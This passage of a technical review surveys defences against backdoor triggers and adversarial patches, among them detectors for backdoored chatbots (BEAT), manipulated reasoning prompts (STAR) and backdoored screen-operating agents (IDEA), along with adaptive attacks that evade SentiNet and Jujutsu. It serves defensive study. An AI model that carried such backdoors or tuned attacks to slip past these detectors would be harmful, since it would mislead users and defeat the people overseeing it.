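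The method assumes that a trigger shifts the values at some layer of the network in roughly the same direction for every image. If h is the list of values at that layer and b the estimated shift, FIRE replaces h with h − b and lets the rest of the network finish the classification. It estimates b as

b = ½(μ_flagged − μ_clean) + ½(μ_flagged − μ_altered)

where μ_flagged is the average over all flagged images so far, μ_clean is the average over 100 clean images, and μ_altered is the average over copies of the flagged images with blurring and changed colours. FIRE tries the layers in order, starting with the earliest, and returns the first new label that a repair produces.

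The second half of the formula assumes that blurring and colour changes damage a trigger more than they damage real objects, while STRIP and SCALE-UP assume that triggers are sturdier than real objects. Both can be true because a trigger's robustness depends on the disturbance. Blurring destroys a fine pattern that brightening or blending may leave intact.

With only one flagged image, b mostly describes that image, and the repair is weak. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, FIRE recovered the correct label for 22.6% of triggered images when they were the first to arrive and 86.2% when they were the tenth. The network's accuracy on clean images was 91.9%. FIRE's accuracy on the tenth image was higher than ZIP's in all 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. ZIP cleans images with a generative model. FIRE took about 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, and ZIP took about 1.4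 seconds or more.

Ahlers and colleagues also compared FIRE with ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the edges in 3 to 5 milliseconds. FIRE was more accurate on the tenth image in 19 of the 21 combinations, but ShrinkPad was more accurate on the first image in 17. ShrinkPad was therefore the better defence in most of these tests against an attacker who needs only one wrong label.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. When 20% of the flagged images were clean, FIRE's accuracy on the tenth image fell by an average of 4.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10. But with one attack per 10,000 images and a false alarm rate of 1%, FIRE would receive about 100 clean images for each triggered one, and b would reflect ordinary pictures rather than the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues did not test a proportion of clean images close to this.

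### Prompts and reasoning in language models

The same approach can reveal triggers in text. BEAT (Yi et al., 2025) is designed to detect backdoors that make a chatbot answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It joins the incoming prompt to a probe, a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and measures how much the model's responses to the probe change. The model should answer the probe if the prompt contains the trigger and still refuse it otherwise.

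Like STRIP, BEAT combines the incoming input with material that the defender controls, but it looks for an unusual change in the output rather than unusual stability. The defender needs a suitable probe, access to the model's answers but not its weights, and some ordinary prompts to learn how much the answers normally vary. BEAT assumes that the trigger affects refusals in general. A backdoor that only made the model insert errors into computer code would probably leave refusals unchanged, and BEAT would miss it.

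*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different attack, which changes only the prompt. The attacker adds a trigger and a misleading way of reasoning to it, for instance through a service that passes users' questions on to a commercial model. The model then writes out plausible steps that lead to the attacker's wrong answer. Park and colleagues call this an inference-time backdoor, although nobody has altered the model and its weights contain no hidden response.

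STAR's disturbance is to remove the prompt altogether. It compares how likely the model finds its own reasoning with and without the prompt in front of it. For each token r_t, a word or piece of a word, it calculates

s_t = log P(r_t | prompt, earlier reasoning) − log P(r_t | earlier reasoning)

A contrived step should be very likely with the manipulated prompt and unlikely without it. A running total then picks up a sustained series of such tokens:

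g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + s_t − 2)

STAR skips the first 10 tokens, because there is too little earlier reasoning for their probabilities to be stable, and raises an alarm when g_t exceeds 8.5. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.5 without it. With natural logarithms, s_t is 0.6. Subtracting 2 makes the step negative, so g_t stays at zero. If the second probability is 0.01 instead, s_t is 4.5 and each such token adds 2.5. Four in a row bring g_t to 10 and set off the alarm. The subtraction is needed because harmless prompts also make some tokens more likely, such as names and numbers that appear in the question.

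Park and colleagues tested STAR against three attacks on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of reasoning questions. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, STAR detected at least 98.8% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%. The check took less than half a second because it needs only one more pass through the model after the answer is complete.

STAR's results were less consistent on larger models. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it detected one attack on a letter-manipulation task 65.7% of the time. Some of the published figures for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model contradict each other. On the same task, the paper reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.9975 and a detection rate of 40.7% at a false alarm rate of 5%. That detection rate limits the area to about 0.97, so at least one number must be wrong.

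STAR needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services reveal only in part. It uses a fixed threshold, so Park and colleagues say it needs no clean examples, but that threshold didn't suit every model. For one attack on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, STAR ranked attacked and clean answers almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.9997, yet its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was only 0.61 at the standard threshold. A defender would do better to calibrate the threshold on clean answers from the model in use.

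The team also tested an attack that distorts the reasoning from its first words, to exploit the 10 tokens that STAR skips. They conclude that avoiding STAR makes the attack less successful, and in most cases it did. On one set of questions, the attack's success on the smaller Qwen model fell by 87 percentage points. But on another set, with the 32-billion-parameter model, its success rose by 2.8 points, and STAR detected only 24.8% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

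### Agents that operate a screen

A GUI agent is a model that receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the settings", and returns an action, usually a click at certain coordinates. A backdoored agent may ignore the instruction when a particular icon appears. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks whether the instruction still controls the action.

IDEA first compares the agent's internal state, just before it chooses an action, with its states on clean screens. If the state is within the normal range, the check ends. About 5% of clean steps and 98% to 100% of triggered ones go on to two further tests.

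- IDEA replaces the instruction with up to four others that name different items on the screen, and measures how far the internal state moves. If a trigger has taken control, the state should move less than usual.
- IDEA blurs up to four candidate regions of the screen, one at a time, and measures the largest movement. If one region controls the action, the state should move more than usual.

"Usual" depends on how strange the screen is, because both movements tend to be larger when the starting state is far from normal. Kou and colleagues therefore fit a line to each measurement on clean screens. Let u be how far the effect of blurring lies above its line, and v how far the effect of new instructions lies below its own, both in units of the normal spread. The score is

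ρ = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

In one example, u was 1.35 and v was 3.63, which gives a score of about 3.9. Negative values count as zero, so a normal result on one test can't cancel an abnormal result on the other.

The defender sets the threshold using only scores from clean steps. Suppose there are 99 of these scores and the threshold is the highest. If a new clean step comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 1%. This guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many attacks IDEA detects, whereas some masking defences provably withstand a patch of limited size.

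Kou and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and tested it on recorded Android tasks. The table gives the detection rates at a target false alarm rate of 1%. "Distance only" uses just the comparison with normal internal states. The detectors TeCo and IBD-PSC also rely on disturbances and were designed for image classifiers.

| Backdoor | IDEA | Distance only | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
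|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icon in the corner forces a fixed click | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Banner forces a click on itself | 100% | 99.9% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Icon in a random place forces a click on itself | 96.2% | 53.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Faint pattern over the entire screen | 89.8% | 89.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Icon makes the agent type the attacker's text | 99.9% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |

IDEA's actual false alarm rate was 0.6% to 0.8%. In a separate comparison, STRIP detected 93.7% of attacks with the fixed click but at most 16.9% of any other kind. SCALE-UP never raised an alarm because too many of its scores tied at the threshold. STRIP and SCALE-UP expect a fixed set of labels, so their poor results here are weak evidence about how well they work on image classifiers. Most of IDEA's advantage over the simple distance comes from the randomly placed icon, which leaves the agent's internal state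 close to normal. On three of the other four backdoors, the simple distance was within a fraction of a percentage point of IDEA, and on the full-screen pattern it was less than one point behind.

Kou and colleagues chose the formula for ρ after seeing results for all five backdoors, then tested it unchanged on two new cases. IDEA detected 97.5% of attacks that used a pattern of random noise, while distance alone detected 99.8%. When the icon was in a random place and the model was a different one with 7 billion parameters, IDEA detected 88.3% of attacks and distance alone 30.1%. An earlier version of IDEA's score, based on the ratio of the two movements, detected 94.8% of these attacks but only 22.8% of the noise attacks. IDEA was not the best method in either test, but it was the only one that worked well in both. Two cases are still few, and the main evaluation used a single small model.

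IDEA needs the model's weights and several hundred clean steps for calibration. It detected 88.3% of the full-screen attacks with 400 clean steps, but only 71.5% with 200. It added 0.034 seconds to a normal step of 0.65 seconds, and a further 0.79 seconds when it ran both tests.

For each alarm, IDEA also returns the region whose blurring had the largest effect, so that a person can inspect it. The region's centre lay inside the trigger in 86% to 99% of correct alarms for the fixed click, the banner and the icon in a random place, but in only 49% for the backdoor that types text. The region rarely matched the trigger's outline, and it does not help locate a pattern that covers the screen.

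Even a low per-step false alarm rate adds up over a task. If an agent takes 20 steps and each independently has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm, false alarms will interrupt about 13% of clean tasks at least once. IDEA hands each flagged step to a person and doesn't try to correct the action, because a compromised agent might repeat the same action.

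## Detecting patches from image and activation statistics

SentiNet, Jujutsu and STRIP all depend on the attack working on more than one image. An attacker who only wants to pass as somebody else can use an object that works on a single face, such as specially made eyeglass frames. In *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that SentiNet detected 0.7% of face attacks of this kind.

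Their own detector, TaintRadar, uses only the image being checked. It covers the region that contributes most to the prediction and measures how far the predicted label falls in the model's ranking of labels. An attacker's label should fall much further than a correct one, because covering the patch removes the only evidence for it. If the image shows a cat, covering an ear still leaves the tail and whiskers, so "cat" should stay near the top.

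A region that contains the whole cat would cause a false alarm, so TaintRadar narrows it first. It finds the labels whose logits rise most when the region is covered, maps the area that was suppressing each label, and keeps only the area that these maps share. This helps because a patch suppresses many labels from one place, while different parts of a natural object tend to suppress different labels. TaintRadar detected over 73% of the face attacks, and over 93% of attacks on photographs of scenes at a false alarm rate of 6%. It needs no training and adds about 80 milliseconds per image.

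Other detectors look for signs of a patch, such as unusually varied pixels, tightly packed activations or a region that doesn't match its surroundings. Much of this research concerns object detectors.

### Patches that hide people

A hiding attack makes an object detector miss an object, usually the person wearing the patch, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 physical attacks on person detectors that use ordinary cameras, and eight of the 11 take the form of clothing.

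SentiNet's pasting test can't detect a hiding attack, because the attack removes a bounding box and produces no label that could carry over to other images. A statistical detector can still work, since the patch has to be somewhere in the image.

Researchers usually measure these attacks by average precision (AP), which combines the share of real objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%. In AP@0.5, a box counts as correct if it and the true box overlap in at least half of the total area they cover.

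### Unusual pixels

Jedi (2023) looks for regions of high entropy, which it computes from the pixel values in a small window rather than from the classifier's probabilities, as STRIP does. A window of sky in a single shade has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window with 16 equally common shades has 4 bits. Patches tend to have high entropy because the attacker packs a lot of detail into a small area, but gravel and leaves can have high entropy too.

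As *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes it, Jedi sets its entropy threshold partly from the incoming image and partly from statistics of clean images, then discards scattered high-entropy areas. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images, turns the remaining fragments into a complete mask. Jedi then fills in the masked area and runs the model again. A change in the output suggests an attack.

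The autoencoder was trained on patches. Jedi's developers released two versions of it, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues explain are for different types of patch attack. A defender therefore has to choose a version without knowing the attack. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that Jedi detected about 90% of patches on average, but it did much worse in two later comparisons by other teams.

PAD uses no patches in training. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, start from the idea that a patch has nothing to do with the scene around it. They measure how much one window reveals about its neighbour with mutual information:

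I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the entropy of window A, and H(A|B) is the entropy that remains once window B is known. Suppose half the pixels in each window are dark and half are light, so H(A) is 1 bit. If dark pixels in A always line up with dark pixels in B, knowing B removes all uncertainty about A, and the mutual information I is 1 bit. If they line up at random, I is 0. PAD averages I over the four neighbouring windows.

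A patch unrelated to its surroundings should have low mutual information with them, but in the published steps, PAD later keeps the parts of its map with the highest values. The description may leave out a step that inverts the map. Or the map may work for a different reason. Mutual information estimates from small windows come out too high where pixel values vary a lot, so a noisy patch could stand out even if it shares no information with its surroundings.

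PAD also uses differences in image quality. JPEG compression describes each block of an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of some step. Suppose the photograph was saved with a step of 10 and the patch with a step of 7. Resaving the combined image with a step of 10 leaves a background value of 40 unchanged but changes a patch value from 63 to 60. PAD saves the image at several quality settings and maps the squared change in each pixel.

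PAD then takes a weighted sum of the two maps and discards values below a fixed percentile for that image. It removes small specks and compares what remains with the outlines from Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides an image into regions. If enough of a region lies within the remaining area, PAD paints the whole region black.

Because PAD sets its threshold at a fixed percentile, some pixels pass it in every image, including clean ones, and PAD relies on the later steps to remove them. The compression clue is probably weaker for printed patches, because the camera records and compresses the patch and the scene together.

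### Unusual activations

Themis, presented by Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, uses activations inside the network to detect patches. They studied the 200 strongest first-layer activations for each of 12,000 images. These formed a single cluster in about 86% of patched images and more than three clusters in about 80% of clean images.

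Themis uses this difference in three steps.

1. It marks every first-layer activation above 75% of the image's maximum.
2. It slides a window across the map. If marked activations fill more than 85% of the window, the area becomes a candidate, and Themis merges candidates that overlap heavily.
3. It covers the candidates one at a time and runs the model on each altered image. If covering one candidate changes the output and covering the others doesn't, Themis treats that candidate as the patch and uses the new output.

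Han and colleagues did not train Themis on patches, but its window has to be as large as the largest patch the defender expects. In tests with digital patches on the COCO photo collection, the model still found 22.8% of objects without a defence and 91.4% with Themis. With LGS, an older method that smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, it found 70.8%. On ImageNet, it found 14.0% without a defence, 85.8% with Themis and 59.1% with LGS.

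Z-Mask (2023) compares activations with their normal values on clean images and makes one map for shallow layers and another for deep ones. Two small networks combine the maps into a mask and a single score, and Z-Mask applies the mask if the score exceeds a threshold. The two networks probably learned from patched images, since they have to separate patches from other strong activations.

All these methods may be poor at detecting backdoor triggers. A trigger such as a flower or a plain yellow square doesn't necessarily have high entropy or cause strong first-layer activations. Z-Mask might detect such triggers because it also examines deep layers, but the tests described in this section all used adversarial patches or similar attacks on untampered models.

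### Which detectors learned from patches

NAPGuard (2024) relies on training more than any of the others. It is an object detector with only one class, "patch", and is trained to respond to the fine detail typical of patches. It also filters each incoming image to suppress natural features.

| Detector | Sign of a patch | Patches used in training |
|---|---|---|
| TaintRadar | The label falls far in the ranking when a region is covered | None |
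| PAD | A region differs from its surroundings in content and image quality | None |
| Themis | Strong first-layer activations are tightly packed | None |
| Jedi | Pixels have high entropy | Yes, for the autoencoder |
| Z-Mask | Activations are unusually strong in shallow and deep layers | Probably, for two small networks |
| NAPGuard | The region looks like patches in the training data | Yes |
| SpaNN | Clusters of strong activations change unusually as the threshold rises | Yes, but a clean-only version exists |

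Even a detector that was not trained on patches has settings that the defender must choose. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that the best threshold depends on the images, the model and the attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack can use only the images and the model to choose it.

### SpaNN replaces one threshold with twenty

SpaNN avoids choosing a single threshold by measuring how the pattern of strong activations changes across many.

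1. It takes the output of the first convolutional layer and adds up the channels to get one map, M.
2. It uses 20 thresholds, β = 0, 0.05, and so on up to 0.95. For each one, it makes a binary map with 1 wherever M is at least β times its maximum and 0 elsewhere.
3. It runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points, on the ones in each binary map. Only directly adjacent points can join, a cluster needs at least four, and isolated points are dropped.
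4. It records four statistics per threshold: the number of ones, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in the same cluster, and how much this distance varies between clusters.
5. It rescales the resulting 80 numbers and passes them to a small neural network, which returns a score between 0 and 1.

An invented example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a clean image has a background activation of 1 and two natural areas of nine cells each, with activations of 6 and 4. At β = 0.65, the cut-off is 3.9, so both areas remain and SpaNN counts two clusters and 18 ones. Adding a nine-cell patch with an activation of 10 raises the cut-off to 6.5, which removes both natural areas and leaves one cluster and nine ones. At β = 0, every cell in both images is above the cut-off, so the counts can't distinguish the two images.

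Real images show a similar pattern. In patched images, the number of strong activations falls at lower thresholds than in clean ones, and the number of clusters peaks earlier.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained the small network on clean images and images with a single patch. For person detection, they trained it on one type of optimised patch and tested on another, a natural-looking picture called DM-NAP-Princess. For ImageNet, they optimised a new patch for each image, so the test patches were new but came from the same procedure as the training patches. These patches were 32 pixels wide and covered about 2% of a standard 224-pixel image, but they fooled the classifier 89.6% of the time. A pasting test would probably miss many of them.

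The table gives each detector's accuracy, the share of clean and attacked images it classified correctly. It covers only attacks that changed the model's output. INRIA and Pascal VOC test object detection, and ImageNet tests classification. All the patches were digital.

| Test | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one patch | 90.2% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| INRIA, two patches | 95.1% | 92.6% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
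| Pascal VOC, one patch | 86.1% | 80.5% | 65.2% | 56.7% |
| ImageNet, one patch | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, two patches | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, four patches | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% |

SpaNN's lead over Themis on INRIA with one patch is weak evidence because the patch worked on only 66 of the 288 test images. The published percentages are consistent with a test on those 66 images and 66 clean ones. If so, SpaNN classified 119 of the 132 correctly and Themis 116. SpaNN's lead on Pascal VOC is more convincing because the patch worked on about 1,400 images.

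Themis was slightly better on ImageNet with one patch but little better than guessing with four. Covering one patch leaves the others in place, so the output often doesn't change. SpaNN never checks the output, so it can also detect attacks that fail. On ImageNet images where a single patch hadn't fooled the classifier, SpaNN's accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 59.2% for Themis and 49.8% for Jedi.

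These accuracies don't show how many false alarms a defender would face. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector with 96.7% accuracy could be catching every attack but flagging 6.6% of clean images, or flagging no clean images but missing 6.6% of attacks. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also report each detector's accuracy at its best setting, which a defender couldn't identify without attacked images.

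They then trained a version of SpaNN on clean images alone, using random numbers in place of the statistics of attacked images. The next table shows accuracy on single-patch attacks, both successful and failed. The first version's Princess figures are weighted averages of the published results for successful and failed attacks.

| Test | Trained with patches | Trained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|
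| INRIA, same type of patch as in training | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| INRIA, Princess patch | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Pascal VOC, same type of patch as in training | 95.7% | 84.2% |
| Pascal VOC, Princess patch | 85.2% | 71.7% |
| ImageNet, patches made for each image | 96.6% | 93.8% |

The clean-only version is much closer to the aim of this kind of defence. It lost only a few points on INRIA and ImageNet, but more than 11 on Pascal VOC. Both versions must be retrained for each model and dataset, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues consider SpaNN's main limitation.

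GAP is a collection of patched images that NAPGuard's developers built. SpaNN did better than NAPGuard on the patch types in GAP that NAPGuard had not trained on, but the hardest part of the collection has 584 attacked images and only 16 clean ones, so a single false alarm there changes the false alarm rate by more than six percentage points.

### A shared benchmark for object detectors

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks on 11 object detectors to make 94 patches, then applied each patch digitally to photographs from INRIA and COCO, which gave 94,000 images. The attacker had full access to the object detector but, in the main comparison, did not tune the patches against the defences.

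The table ranks nine of the defences by AP@0.5 for people under hiding attacks, averaged over the object detectors. Zheng and colleagues tested the other two, which come with proofs, separately.

| Defence | Method | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model that finds areas unlike clean images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Differences in content and image quality | 76.1% | 41.0% |
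| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Smoothing of sharp pixel changes | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| AdYOLO | Object detector with an added "patch" class | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | Trained patch segmentation | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | High-entropy regions | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Z-Mask | Unusually strong activations | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% |
| No defence | | 30.7% | n/a |

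The top three are too close for their order to mean much, but NutNet has a clear lead in the worst case. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. A defence can also make detection worse. On YOLOv7, AP under attack was 65.1% with no defence, 63.7% with NutNet and 56.5% with DIFFender.

The ranking measures how well the object detector works after a repair, not how often a defence raises a correct alarm. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches far better than any other method's, and NutNet's were average, but NutNet let fewer attacks succeed than NAPGuard did. A defender who wants an alarm may therefore prefer NAPGuard if the patches resemble those in its training data. The comparison did not include Themis or SpaNN.

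Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches are harder to defend against. SAC left AP unchanged at 73.5% for one such attack, GNAP, but raised it from 36.6% to 48.8% for T-SEA, whose patches look artificial. Comparing only these gains is misleading, because GNAP did much less damage to begin with and AP after the defence was still far higher for GNAP than for T-SEA.

The masks are better evidence. The two defences that had learned from patches, NAPGuard and SAC, did much worse on unfamiliar ones. NAPGuard's overlap score, calculated for masks as it is for boxes, fell from 77% on T-SEA to 11% on GNAP, and SAC's fell from 21% to almost zero. PAD, which had not learned from patches, scored about the same on both (24% and 25%), though its masks were never very accurate.

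Earlier researchers thought natural-looking patches were hard to detect because they lacked high-frequency detail, meaning rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in this detail between natural-looking and artificial patches. But on a standard measure of similarity between sets of images, the artificial patches resembled one another and not the natural-looking ones. This suggests that the difficulty comes from a lack of variety in the training data.

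Retraining supports this explanation. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, AdYOLO and NAPGuard on their own, more varied patches, AP rose by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The gain averaged about 29 points on two attacks missing from the new training data and about 10 on the five it included. Much of the gain on the missing attacks came from SAC, whose AP on one of them rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. AdYOLO gained only four points on the same attack.

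### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels, taking 540 frames in total. Defences that had done well on digital patches generally did well here too, except for PAD. It found and removed patches, but it also mistook people for patches and painted over them, and it fell behind many other defences.

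The attacks weakened as the camera moved away, with AP rising from 60% to 85% by nine metres. The defences did worst when the camera faced the patch almost directly. The test averaged only 18 frames per patch, so it is better for revealing a large failure such as PAD's than for ranking the other methods.

Han and colleagues tested Themis on videos of people walking indoors and outdoors in an adversarial T-shirt, where the patch changes shape from frame to frame as the fabric folds and stretches. The undefended object detector found its targets 4.4% of the time, and Themis raised this to at least 93.8%. Average precision over a range of stricter overlap requirements rose from 0.03 to 0.66.

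Themis searched for the patch in only one frame in ten and used the motion between frames to predict its position in the rest. This worked nearly as well as searching every frame and took much less computation. The videos came from the team that designed the T-shirt attack, so they are good evidence that Themis can handle moving cloth but provide little evidence about other printed patterns.

### Patches the detector has never seen

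A team can easily overestimate a trained detector by testing it on the same patches it was trained on. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) measured this effect with ten patches applied digitally to photographs from COCO and ImageNet. They extracted features from each image with a standard network, then trained a simple classifier on clean images and images with one of the patches. They tested it on new photographs with the same patch, and then on photographs with the other nine.

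With familiar patches, the most accurate combination was a VGG16 network and an AdaBoost classifier, at 99.3% on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. With unfamiliar patches, it was a vision transformer (ViT) and a linear classifier fitted by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), at 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet.

The drop between these figures is about 20 points, but they come from different detectors. The table shows results for the same detector on both tests. The figures are averages of the published results for the ten patches, except for the unfamiliar-patch results for ViT.

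| Detector | Photographs | Familiar patch | Unfamiliar patches | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with SGD | COCO | 97.8% | 71.2% | 26.6 |
| VGG16 with SGD | ImageNet | 97.9% | 69.3% | 28.6 |
| ViT with SGD | COCO | 96.8% | 79.9% | 16.9 |
| ViT with SGD | ImageNet | 96.5% | 76.9% | 19.6 |

A defender who compared these detectors on familiar patches would have chosen VGG16, which did worse on unfamiliar ones. On COCO, the ViT detector's accuracy on unfamiliar patches also varied with the training patch, from 73% to 86%. Adding noise to the test images lowered its average accuracy by five or six points.

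Training on a single patch makes the task harder than it needs to be, since a real defender could use many. But the test was also too easy because the unfamiliar patches were closely related to the training patch. All ten came from the same published collection and had been optimised against the same three networks.

SpaNN's accuracy fell less when the type of patch changed, by about 6 points on INRIA and 10 on Pascal VOC. Its 80 statistics describe how activations cluster and contain little about what a patch looks like, which may help it recognise new types of patch. However, the two studies used different tasks and patches, so the smaller drop is only weak evidence that the statistics help.

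## Attacks that the detectors miss

Most of the attackers in the tests so far ignored the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and tunes the attack against it. Chou and colleagues note that many earlier defences did not adequately protect networks against attackers who knew how the defences worked, so they assumed an attacker with full knowledge of SentiNet. An attack that isn't tuned against a detector can also go undetected if it doesn't fit the detector's assumptions, for example because it is too large or works on only one image.

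### Influence and concealment

SentiNet can only test regions that Grad-CAM highlights, so an attacker who controlled the saliency map could avoid the pasting test. Chou and colleagues argue that this is hard because a patch must strongly influence the prediction, and Grad-CAM maps that influence. A weaker patch would be harder to find, but it would also fool the classifier less often.

In some networks, this link is exact. To calculate a logit, ResNet-50 averages each feature map of its last convolutional layer, takes a weighted sum of the averages and adds a constant b_c. The cells of the Grad-CAM map, before ReLU removes the negative ones, then add up to the logit minus that constant:

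Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) = s_c − b_c

The map therefore divides the logit among the parts of the image. Suppose "banana" has a logit of 9 and "toaster" a logit of 2. To make "toaster" the top class, a patch that changes only the "toaster" logit has to add more than 7, and this increase has to appear somewhere in the map. VGG16, which Chou and colleagues attacked, has more layers between the feature maps and the logits, so the equation doesn't hold exactly. Only experiments can show how far an attacker can separate influence from saliency in that network.

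Chou and colleagues could make an image's map look like that of a patched image by altering every pixel, which an attacker with a sticker can't do. They then changed only the top-left corner and tried to move the highlighted area to the bottom right, but it stayed near the altered pixels. This was a single illustrated example, so it is weak evidence that misdirection always fails.

Their largest experiment tried to produce patches that fooled VGG16 without being highlighted in the saliency map. For each of several weightings of these two goals, they made 40 patches and put each on 100 ImageNet photographs. They counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the highlighted region was below 0.5. Patches that fooled the network more often were hidden less often, and at the best weighting only about 10% of attempts achieved both goals.

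### What a 10% success rate means

The experiment supports the idea of a trade-off, but 10% is not the rate at which adaptive patches get past SentiNet. Chou and colleagues judged whether a patch was hidden only by how much the highlighted region overlapped it, and did not report pasting the highlighted regions onto other images. A region containing 40% of a patch might still change the model's predictions on the test images and set off an alarm, while one containing 60% might not, so the true rate could be lower or higher.

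The ordinary toaster patch fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 5 of 400 photographs, or 1.25%. If the 10% figure is roughly right, an attacker who knew about the detector was about eight times as likely to succeed undetected.

The 10% is also an average over 40 patches, and an attacker would use the most effective one. Chou and colleagues describe the variation between patches as slight, so that patch may not have done much better than the average.

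An attacker who can try repeatedly may be satisfied with 10%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.9^n

which is 65% for 10 attempts and 90% for 22. This would be a serious weakness in a website that accepts pictures from anyone.

However, failed attempts may reveal the attacker. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed undetected, 20% set off an alarm and 70% do neither. The chance of an undetected success before the first alarm is 10/(10 + 20), or one in three. An operator who blocks a user after the first alarm is much safer than one who only discards the flagged image.

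A system that processes video can also combine several frames. Chou and colleagues suggest a majority vote over ten frames. On their video of the banana, this gave the correct label throughout the clean footage and rejected the footage with the printed patch, which was not adaptive. If an adaptive patch succeeded undetected in 10% of frames, independently each time, it would do so in six or more of ten frames in only about one vote in 7,000. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that escapes detection in one will probably escape it in the next, and voting would help less than this calculation suggests.

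### Parts of SentiNet that nobody attacked

The introduction to *SentiNet* mentions seven attacks on the detector's components, but the paper describes only six and reports experiments only for the three on the saliency map. One of the other three targets the inert pattern, which the defender can choose after the model is trained.

The remaining two attacks target the extra labels SentiNet uses to refine its mask, so that the subtraction removes too much or too little. Chou and colleagues argue that a patch would struggle to interfere with these labels while still controlling the prediction. They also inspected selective search and concluded that someone who controls a small part of the image probably can't steer the search. They did not run either attack, and invite other researchers to explore the first. In their summary, they write that an "evaluation" supports these conclusions, which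 overstates what they did.

Such an attack might achieve little even if it worked, because SentiNet always tests the original mask as well. When Chou and colleagues left out the subtraction, SentiNet did worse on faces and traffic signs, but hardly any worse on the toaster patch.

A bigger gap is that Chou and colleagues attacked SentiNet's components one at a time and did not test a patch tuned against the whole process, from the saliency map to the fitted boundary. Their results are decent evidence that Grad-CAM is hard to fool with a small patch, but weaker evidence that SentiNet as a whole can withstand a fully informed attacker.

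### Adaptive attacks on Jujutsu

Chen and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on Jujutsu with patches covering 7% of the image. One aimed to prevent the patch from being the most salient area. The other aimed to make the model still predict the attacker's label after Jujutsu had repaired part of the suspicious box. The table gives average success rates over four datasets.

| Attack | Defence | Attack success |
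|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | None | 99% |
| Patch made to avoid the locator | Jujutsu | 4.9% |
| Patch made to survive a repair of half the box | Jujutsu, repairing half the box | 48% |
| Patch made to survive a repair of half the box | Jujutsu, repairing the whole box | 22% |

Chen and colleagues explain the fall to 4.9% as Chou and colleagues explain their own result, by saying that making the patch less salient also makes it less effective. Jujutsu uses pixel gradients, which don't add up to the logit as a Grad-CAM map can, so the experiment is the only evidence for the trade-off here.

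The attacker in that experiment had limited computing power. Chen and colleagues used 200 training images, compared with 2,000 for an ordinary patch, and averaged five noisy copies of each image instead of 50. Even so, making one patch for Places365 took about 18 days, and they estimate that their previous settings would have taken about 540. They checked that using fewer copies made little difference to the saliency map. But a patch trained on a tenth of the images may be weaker, and they do not report how well an ordinary patch trained on the same 200 images works.

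An ordinary patch can also succeed more than 4.9% of the time. On CelebA, a patch covering 5% of the image and not tuned against Jujutsu fooled the classifier and escaped the pasting test in about a quarter of attempts. The 4.9% is an average over four datasets, so the comparison is not exact, but the CelebA result is a good reason not to treat 4.9% as the worst case.

The attack on the repair step was more successful. When Jujutsu repaired half the pixels in the box, the attack succeeded 28% to about 60% of the time, depending on the dataset. In many of these cases Jujutsu had detected the patch but cancelled the alarm because the repaired image still had the attacker's label. Repairing half the box had given the best results on the video of a printed patch, so a defender who chose that setting based on the video would be much more exposed to this attack.

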